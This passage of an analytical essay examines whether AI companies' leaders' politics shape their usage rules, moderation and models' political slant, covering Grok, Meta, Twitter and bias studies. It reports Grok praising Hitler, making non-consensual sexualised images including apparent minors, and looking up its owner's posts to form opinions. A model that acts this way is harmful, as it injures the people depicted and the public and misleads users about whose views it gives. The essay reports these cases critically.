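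| Companies should restrict speech as little as possible | Models refuse fewer requests for offensive or disputed speech, and the company worries more about political slant | Refusals and slant testing match those at companies whose leaders want tighter limits |
| Society should reduce inequality | The company pays more attention to unfair bias and lost jobs | Companies with more egalitarian leaders or staff do no more of this work than similar companies |
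| The nation's interests should come first | The company pays more attention to misuse by foreign governments and groups | It gives the same attention to equally dangerous misuse at home, or companies with less nationalist leaders are just as concerned about foreign misuse |

Opposition to regulation is easy to misread as indifference to safety. An executive may think that engineers understand the dangers better than legislators do, and so pay for a large safety team while fighting a testing law. OpenAI's president funded a campaign against state AI laws, yet the company delayed a model over safety concerns in 2026, as Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) noted. The finding about "fair weather supporters" suggests a harder test, which is whether a company keeps its voluntary commitments in a bad year or when a competitor is ahead.

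A company's own political spending is a weaker sign. OpenAI declined to make gifts like Anthropic's to Public First Action. Lehane said this was because OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. A company could take that position whether or not it wanted a new law.

A company's support for free speech would likely affect only some refusals. It gives the company a reason to let its model write a crude joke about a politician, but not to let it help with a nerve agent. If a model became more willing to do both, commercial pressure or general carelessness would explain the change better than support for free speech. If it became more willing to mock only one party, partisanship would be the better explanation.

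Egalitarian beliefs about wealth also need to be separated from those about race. A founder who wants higher taxes on the rich might care about workers who lose their jobs to AI but have little interest in whether a model treats racial groups alike. The influence of nationalist beliefs is difficult to test because a company that sells to the Pentagon has a commercial motive to emphasise foreign threats, whatever its leaders believe.

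### Where the effects would show

Researchers could look for these effects in at least five places:

- Budgets and staffing show which harms a company pays people to work on. A safety team can shrink because a leader cut it or because its members resigned, so researchers need to know why people left.
- Published frameworks show which dangers a company tests for and when it changed the list. The dates matter, because a belief can't explain a change that came before it.
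- Usage rules show what customers may do. Contracts with governments may differ from the public rules, so researchers should compare the two where they can.
- Release decisions are expensive, which makes them better evidence than statements. A company that delays a profitable model gives up money.
- Research output shows what a company's scientists study, or at least what the company lets them publish.

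Adding all of these into one safety score would be a mistake. Ozgen and colleagues found that companies that do more responsible things often do more irresponsible things too. Similarly, an AI company could publish more safety research than its competitors and also release riskier models.

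## Do companies' rules on speech follow their leaders' politics?

Speech rules match a leader's opinions most closely at xAI, where Elon Musk wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions and the company built one. The match is looser at other companies. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful posts under the same chief executive, and the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic don't follow a left-right pattern.

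### What the rules cover now

In 2026 xAI renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Its usage rules sound a lot like OpenAI's. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) promises to "maximize your control" over the service, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promise almost the same thing in almost the same words. The prohibitions differ more:

| Subject | SpaceXSI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
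| Hatred | No rule on hate speech, but bans on "pro-terrorist activities" and on promoting serious harm to human life | Bans on harassment and hate-based violence |
| False information | Bans on forged documents, defamation and deceptive impersonation | Bans on deceit, defamation and impersonation |
| Sexual images of real people | Ban on undressing people or showing them in a sexual context | Ban on non-consensual intimate content |
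| Political campaigns | No rule | Ban on campaigning and lobbying |

SpaceXSI also bans content that breaks local law. This ban covers a good deal of hate speech in Germany but very little in the United States, where most hate speech is legal.

Anthropic's rules on hatred are broader than SpaceXSI's. Its *Usage Policy* is meant to prevent "real-world harm", and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses against promoting "hateful behavior" or discrimination based on race, national origin, gender and other traits. Asking for a pamphlet that urges employers not to hire immigrants would probably break Anthropic's rules, but perhaps not SpaceXSI's. OpenAI deals with hateful language mostly in its Model Spec, which tells models to avoid hateful content aimed at protected groups. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned hate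 speech, non-consensual intimate images and deceptive claims about elections.

OpenAI has stricter rules on political campaigns than Anthropic or SpaceXSI do. It also refuses to carry political advertisements, according to its post on the 2026 elections. Since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic support similar candidates, party loyalty probably doesn't explain the difference.

### How Grok's instructions changed in 2025

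Musk presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" competitors. He wanted it to be "maximally truth-seeking", according to the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin). The Decoder reported that he also said he wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts".

Much of the evidence on how xAI pursued these aims comes from Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. A company can edit this text without retraining the model, so it can quickly change the product to suit a leader's wishes.

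In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He said that Musk had played no part in it and that the company had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. If that is right, politics affected the product without an order from the company's leaders, perhaps because the employee guessed what Musk would like.

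In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's prompt in breach of company policies. It then began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

The worst episode began over a weekend in July, when xAI told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI also told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims that day and paused Grok's replies in the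 evening. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI later gave a different explanation. It blamed an update made late on 7 July, which included the instruction "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the prompts xAI had published (Willison (2026) collects his posts on the company). So the remedy for May's incident, publishing the prompts, had not let outsiders see the instruction that xAI considered responsible for July's.

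Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on controversial subjects. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for what Musk or the company had said. The company then added an instruction telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

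#### Policy or loss of control?

xAI chose to make Grok more willing to offend, but there is no good evidence that it wanted praise for Hitler. It stopped those replies within a day and apologised.

It is not surprising that the result differed from the instruction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. Some studies found that stating values in a prompt reduced unsafe answers, while others found that models behaved unsafely despite explicit directions. A prompt is therefore decent evidence of what a company wants, but much weaker evidence of what its model will do.

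But a badly worded prompt can't be the whole explanation. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety in general. His argument is persuasive, though he offered no experiment to support it. If he is right, xAI did not intend the output, but its earlier choices had made it more likely.

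### The sexualised images of early 2026

It is harder to call the sexual images an accident, because xAI had plenty of warning.

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. In spring 2025, xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. The company had previously told reviewers to skip such content so that Grok would not learn to make it, but had dropped that advice by summer. A worker on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. A post in June about Grok altering photos of real women got more than 27 million views.

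Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of the year. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)).

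In December, xAI added Grok's image-editing tools to X, where anyone could use them on a photograph in a public post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

#### What the company changed

xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying customers, which critics called making money from abuse. On 14 January it went further. According to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, it announced two restrictions:

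- The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user.
- Grok on X would not generate pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal.

Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok. The Washington Post found that people in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

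xAI also changed its written rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) already banned pornographic images of real people and the sexualisation of children, but it did not mention undressing people, and a picture of a woman in a bikini might not count as pornography. The August 2026 version bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". It also drops the statement that customers could use the service "as you see fit".

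The limits announced in January did not end the abuse. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March. They examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. They used an AI model to find sexualised pictures of real people, and human reviewers to check its judgments. In about 1,500 of the conversations examined, or 3%, Grok made such a picture without the person's consent. Most targets were women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

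Fontana and colleagues started collecting data after the January restrictions, so their figures can't show how much those restrictions helped. The figures also cover only public conversations on X, not what people made in the app.

#### Why did it take so long?

The Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, arguing that Grok's permissiveness was deliberate. Virginia alleged in its complaint that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). The complaint cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was under age. SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. The company has also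 sued some users.

The images of children broke xAI's own rules, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted at the time, so they were not company policy. But the company did choose to permit more sexual content, keep a tiny safety team and release the tool to everyone. It also did little about the undressing problem for about seven months after the widely viewed post in June, although it had removed Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction within days. Because xAI had been warned repeatedly, its neglect was closer to a decision than an accident.

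Musk's beliefs could explain some of that neglect. Futurism's *Safety Last* cites a former employee who said Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Musk said Grok's principle was to obey the law of each country or state. The January restrictions followed that principle closely, since one applied only where the images were illegal. A company mainly concerned about harm would have had no reason to draw that line, because the images are just as humiliating for a woman in a country that permits them.

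Money is also a good explanation. Musk wanted more users and promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok. Average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. An owner who sees restrictions as censorship would readily remove ones that were also losing him customers, so the two motives are hard to separate.

Neither motive is particularly right-wing. Many social conservatives want tighter limits on pornography, so someone who knew only that Musk had moved to the right might have predicted stricter rules on sexual images. His view of speech restrictions predicts the rules much better than his move to the right does.

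Even the law may have influenced X mainly where somebody could sue. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which researchers reported sexual images on X. X quickly removed images reported as copyright violations, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual. A specific EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

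### Meta changed its rules but kept its leader

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on users to correct false posts instead. It also rewrote its rules on hate speech for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Meta's new rules let people say that someone is mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. They also allow arguments for keeping one sex out of military, police and teaching jobs, and they no longer prohibit denying that a protected group exists, CNN (2025) reported. Slurs and Holocaust denial remain forbidden. Meta deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", and *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneide, 2025) found that it had also removed every mention of offline violence that hate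 speech might cause.

Meta said that it wanted to allow more speech and that its automated systems had made too many mistakes. The new rule on mental illness includes a separate reason, that people discuss gender and homosexuality in political and religious debate.

Others thought Meta made the changes because of Trump. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described the company as repositioning itself for his presidency. Trump said the changes were "probably" a response to threats he had made against Mark Zuckerberg, but this isn't strong evidence because he had an obvious interest in taking the credit. One critic called the new policy "a tactic to earn favor" (Fortune, 2025).

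Zuckerberg ran the company both when it set up the fact-checking programme in 2016 and when it ended the programme, so fixed beliefs alone can't explain both decisions. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have disliked the programme and felt free to drop it only after the election. He may also have been responding to pressure both times.

#### What happened on Meta's platforms?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. The group based this forecast on its analysis of the announced policies, not on a count of what Meta later left online.

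In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. It also reported that bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%.

These figures are some evidence against a sudden collapse, but they are a poor measure of hate speech. When a company relaxes a rule, posts that used to break it drop out of the count. A post calling gay people mentally ill broke Meta's rules in December but was allowed in February, so the amount of rule-breaking Meta measured could fall while the number of such posts rose. To measure the change, outside researchers would have to apply one fixed definition to posts from both periods.

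### Twitter before and after Musk

Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effect of a leader's beliefs. The owner changed overnight, while the law and most of the users stayed the same. Several researchers applied the same definition of hate speech to posts from before and after the purchase, which is very difficult to do with Meta's figures.

In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey and colleagues (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets between 1 October and 29 November 2022. The average hateful share of these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter. It then fell, but still tended to reach levels above October's peak. The number of hateful tweets also rose sharply while the volume of ordinary tweets, measured from a sample, stayed steady, so the increase wasn't just a result of people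 tweeting more.

The quadrupling applies only to users who posted hate. Suppose 1% of users belong to this group and hateful posts rise from 2% to 8% of their tweets. If everybody tweets equally often, these users' hateful posts rise from 0.02% to 0.08% of all tweets. That could still matter a great deal to the people they target, but most users might not notice it.

*X-posing Free Speech* (2024) criticises earlier work for mainly counting hateful posts, and also examines who interacted with whom. The study used 32 ethnic slurs from a Wikipedia list to collect tweets from the month before and the month after Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. It found that some kinds of hate increased, particularly against LGBTQ people and liberals. A list of slurs is a fairly crude tool, because it misses hatred in polite language and picks up people who quote a slur to complain about it.

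Two months is too short to show whether the change lasted. A longer study by Hickey and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher until at least May 2023. However, the increase began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers said they couldn't attribute it to any particular policy.

It isn't obvious why hate speech rose. The first jump came too soon for Musk to have rewritten many rules, so some of it probably came from users who expected the new owner to tolerate more, or who wanted to test him. He also dismissed about half of the staff within days, which might have increased hate speech even under an owner who did it only to save money. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Musk's arrival changed what people posted than that his political beliefs changed it through the rules.

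In October 2026, Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it remained concerned about how X deals with illegal hate and terrorist material, even though X had become faster at responding (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)). A dislike of censorship doesn't fully explain X's handling of this material, since Musk says he accepts legal limits on speech.

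### Is moderation itself partisan?

People who welcomed these changes often argue that safety teams had been enforcing progressive opinions as if they were neutral rules. Meta's old rule against denying the existence of protected groups is a reasonable example. Its supporters saw it as protection from abuse, but it could stop someone from arguing that a person can't change sex, which many conservatives believe. If the people who write such rules mostly lean left, as most AI researchers do, they might not notice that they are taking a side.

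To support this view, researchers would have to show that companies removed right-wing posts more readily than equally bad left-wing ones. Counting removals isn't enough, because one side may break the rules more often. Suppose each side writes 1,000 posts, and 60 of the right-wing posts and 30 of the left-wing ones break a fair rule. A company that catches 90% of violations on both sides removes 54 right-wing posts and 27 left-wing ones, which is twice as many from the right without any bias in enforcement. If it removed 54 and 15, conservatives would have a real complaint, because it would be catching 90% of right-wing violations and only 50% of left-wing ones.

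The rule itself could still be unfair, so somebody has to decide which posts deserve removal. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing judges could rate the posts without knowing who wrote them or what the company did. Bias would show up as a gap between their ratings and the company's decisions.

Critics of the changes think that dismantling the safety teams was the political act. Meta's new rule helps their case because it allows allegations of mental illness only when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. A company that simply wanted more open debate could have allowed them against any group. Meta's defenders can reply that people disagree about these subjects, so the old rule suppressed the most debate there. That is a fair defence of relaxing the rule on gender identity, but a weaker defence of letting users call gay people mentally ill.

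The critics' case would also be stronger if companies protected the speech of their owners' allies and restricted everyone else's. The clearest example is a February 2025 instruction to Grok that would have hidden criticism of Musk and Trump. Someone who believes in free speech has no reason to want that. But the instruction did not last long, and xAI says one employee was responsible, so it is weak evidence about the company's settled policy.

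The digital rights group EFF partly agreed with each side. It supported Meta's move towards freer expression "regardless of their political motivation" and noted that some of the company's mistakes had "heavily" censored LGBTQ content, but after reading the new rules on hateful conduct, it found them concerning. EFF's example suggests testing Meta's sincerity by checking whether the company has corrected wrongful removals of LGBTQ posts as energetically as it relaxed the rules that conservatives disliked.

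For Grok, paired prompts like the ones Anthropic uses could show whether the model is as willing to mock Republicans as Democrats.

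## Do models' answers reflect the politics of the people who make them?

Most leading models lean somewhat left when they answer political questions, whoever makes them. Grok is the main exception among American models, though how much it differs depends heavily on the test. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in January 2026) makes the best-known case that models reflect their makers' politics. It compares models from different companies and countries but does not measure what anyone at those companies believed.

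### What 19 models wrote about 3,991 people

Models' answers to political questionnaires can change with the wording of the question, so Buyl and colleagues instead asked models to describe people, a request ordinary users also make. They chose 3,991 politically relevant people born after 1850 and prompted each of 19 models in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported.

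One of these people was Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013. The researchers asked Claude to tell them about him, and it wrote that his revelations had sparked a global debate about privacy. In a new conversation, they showed Claude the same text, said "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. Claude had to pick one of five options from "very negative" to "very positive", and it picked "neutral", which counts as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

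One rating means little, so the researchers labelled people with 61 tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. A model that describes environmentalists favourably and nationalists unfavourably would have a high average for the first tag and a low average for the second.

Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, peace, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries rated these people lower, which was the most obvious difference between regions. Russian models rated people associated with anti-imperialism and nationalisation higher than Western models did. The researchers also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights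 activists, while the Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok differed most. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability, and Grok to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, while Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o were closer to Grok.

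### Are the creators the cause?

The results for Claude and GPT-4o fit poorly with the study's title. Anthropic employees who donated to AI-related candidates gave almost entirely to Democrats, and politically active staff at OpenAI supported many of the same people. If models reflected their makers' politics, Claude should have been closer to Gemini than to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. Grok was at the conservative end, as most people would have expected, but with only five American companies in the study, it had a one in five chance of landing there at random.

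Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study, described the finding more carefully in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). He said the models matched "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views, and that the individual effects might be fairly small. According to the study, the researchers did not try to identify causes.

Language is one rival explanation. The same model described people differently in Chinese and in English, and the differences between languages resembled the differences between regions. Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English therefore mixes the effect of language with the effect of who made the model. Language doesn't affect the comparison of Gemini with Grok, since both answered in English.

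Each model rated its own text, which is a problem for every comparison. If two models wrote the same paragraph about a Green politician, but one rated it "positive" (0.75) and the other "neutral" (0.5), the study would record a gap of 0.25 between them even though the text was identical. Having one panel of people, or one fixed set of models, rate all the descriptions would solve this.

Companies also train on different text, which they might choose for cost or quality rather than politics. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, an experimental Gemini from November 2024 and Grok 1.5. These models are now about two years old, and their makers have replaced all of them. Grok 1.5 came before xAI's 2025 instructions about political correctness, so the study can't show what those instructions did.

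Better evidence on whether makers' choices matter concerns countries rather than parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested two versions of seven small models: a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version that had also gone through post-training, in which a company teaches a model how to respond to people. The researchers described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' names and asked the opposite question, to rule out a preference for whichever answer came first.

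Before post-training, most of the models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction that matched their maker's location, with Chinese companies' models moving towards China and Western companies' models away from it. Alibaba's Qwen changed most, from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China. But only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and if each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would match their maker's location, or at least six would go against it, 12.5% of the time. So companies can change which country a model favours through post-training, but this is only modest evidence that they usually do.

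### Would safety training push any model to the left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. If he is right, a conservative and a socialist who each trained a model to be safe would end up with much the same model, and the politics of a company's leaders would matter little unless they gave up on safety. His argument has three premises.

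He starts from the claim that the lean comes from post-training, not from the text models learn from. He cites *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), which gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found that most came out left of centre, while five base models did not. However, the base models answered so incoherently that Rozado called this part of his results inconclusive. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides evidence against the claim. It put models through political role-plays and scored them from −100 (right) to +100 (left). A base version of Qwen scored 25.7 and the post-trained version 26.1. This isn't decisive either, since a base model that can keep up a long role-play may already have had some training in following instructions.

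Hagendorff's next premise is that harmlessness is a left-leaning goal. Companies train models to avoid harm, exclusion and unfairness, which liberals emphasise, but not to respect authority, loyalty or sacred things, which conservatives value in addition. The best objection is that conservatives want to prevent harm too, but disagree with liberals about what counts as harm. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child, or that short prison sentences lead to more murders, is worried about harm. Training for harmlessness would then push a model left only if the people who write the guidelines and grade the answers have a left-leaning idea of harm, so the creators' beliefs would matter after all.

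His third premise is that truthful models accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. He cites an experiment in which training for truthfulness increased left-leaning bias. This is persuasive for questions of fact, but climate science can't settle how high taxes should be or whether to abolish the death penalty, and models lean left on those questions too. Which party a fact favours can also change. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that most Republicans used to proudly cite the evidence against tariffs.

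Even if all three premises were true of current training, they wouldn't make the lean inevitable. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two colleagues found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hagendorff would probably reply that giving false claims equal time is dishonest, which is a good objection when the topic is vaccines but not when it is the electoral college.

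A weaker version of his argument seems more plausible. The LessWrong post suggests that companies work hardest to stop models producing slurs and threats, which often appear online alongside praise for Donald Trump. A model trained to avoid slurs might also learn to avoid ordinary conservative opinions, though nobody intended it. The post offers no experiment, but a researcher could test the idea by training two copies of a base model, giving only one of them examples of hate speech to avoid, and comparing their answers to political questions.

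We therefore can't treat the lean that most models share as a sign of their makers' politics. Left-leaning staff could produce it, but so could safety training, training text from the internet, or the wish to sell one model in places with different politics. Differences between companies' models are better evidence of their makers' politics.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, for example, one version complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country is being invaded. A grading model, GPT-5, looks for five faults:

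- dismissing the user's opinion
- amplifying the user's anger
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about 30% less biased. Angry liberal questions distorted the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

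OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's paired-prompt test, described in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The test covered competitors' models too:

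| Model | Company | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

The scores that Anthropic reported for its models in 2026 are almost the same.

Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude on this test, even though Anthropic wrote it and had its own model grade it. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic says these prompts can noticeably affect the result. Llama's score also depends on which model grades it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when GPT-5 was the grader, it sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

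Grok's score of 96% means that it helps both sides about equally when someone asks it to argue a case. The score doesn't measure which side its answers favour when the user hasn't chosen one, and those answers could still consistently favour the same side.

### A short answer is often one-sided

In The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to each model, asked for answers of at most 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Gemini included arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning ones even more often.

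OpenAI said it couldn't replicate these findings. The LessWrong post did get similar results with the Post's instructions, then showed how much they depended on those instructions. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
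| No instructions, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view on the fringe questions, such as whether America should conquer territory for its resources. Leaving these questions out makes sense if we want to measure bias against real conservatives.

But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under the post's stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers on the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. So two companies whose politically active staff support similar candidates produced models with quite different slants. Differences in how they train for balance seem to explain this better than differences in ideology. The post includes no retest of Grok.

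### How far does Grok differ?

Grok's lean is largest in tests that make a model take a position. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, a model might be told that its city has promised to protect undocumented immigrants, then pressed increasingly hard to take a side. Grok averaged −8, while Claude averaged 25, Gemini 28, GPT 29 and Llama 39.

Grok's score was not significantly different from zero because its answers varied so much between the 20 scenarios. Comparing it with other companies' models is more useful. The gap between Grok and GPT was 37 points, about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

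Zero may not be the neutral score, because the models that judged the role-plays gave a deliberately balanced response +15.5. Relative to that score, Grok is about 23 points to the right, Llama about 23 to the left, and Claude 9 to the left. This correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced response.

The most detailed comparison from 2026 comes from Sweden. Before the September election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for speeches, essays, letters and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Another model scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it). When the prompt didn't call the proposal good or bad, Grok 4.3 stood out on migration, crime and gender:

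| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport people immediately for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

This might be partly because Grok tended to argue for whatever the prompt proposed, and many of the prompts asked why Sweden should do something. For 50 of the 107 proposals, most of Grok's texts gave only supporting arguments, compared with two for ChatGPT. A model that does this would score high on support for deportation without being right-wing. The best evidence of a real lean is the third legal gender, a progressive proposal that Grok supported less than the other models did.

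The differences were smaller across all the issues that the researchers could compare with party positions. Grok was on average 1.57 points from the nationalist Sweden Democrats and 1.92 from the Left Party, while Claude was 1.72 from both. Every model was closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model's distances from the parties differed by a statistically significant amount. They also had not finished checking the automated scores against human ones.

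Grok also seems to have changed over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. Its owner's politics could explain the shift, but so could the company trying to please the government.

#### A test of Musk's own preferences

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, came closer than the other researchers to testing an owner's beliefs directly. They used a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals to compare American politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Nine out of ten Republicans' biographies were rated more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with only about half of Democrats'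 biographies.

When the researchers took account of how members of Congress had voted, they found that Grokipedia made the most conservative politicians sound more conservative and the most liberal ones more liberal, a different pattern from the apparent favouritism towards Republicans. From the most liberal voting records to the most conservative, the apparent politics of the biography's author changed about twice as much on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The model may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

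They then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000. These Republicans' biographies had shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without Musk's money. The difference could easily be due to chance. The result rules out a large extra shift for Musk's allies, but not a general preference for his opinions on issues such as immigration. The program also can't always distinguish a sentence that endorses a conservative position from one that only describes it.

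#### Other companies with right-leaning leaders

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "conservative principles". In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Rozado showed that a modest amount of political training data can move a model to a chosen part of the spectrum, so Gab may lack the skill or money to change a model thoroughly.

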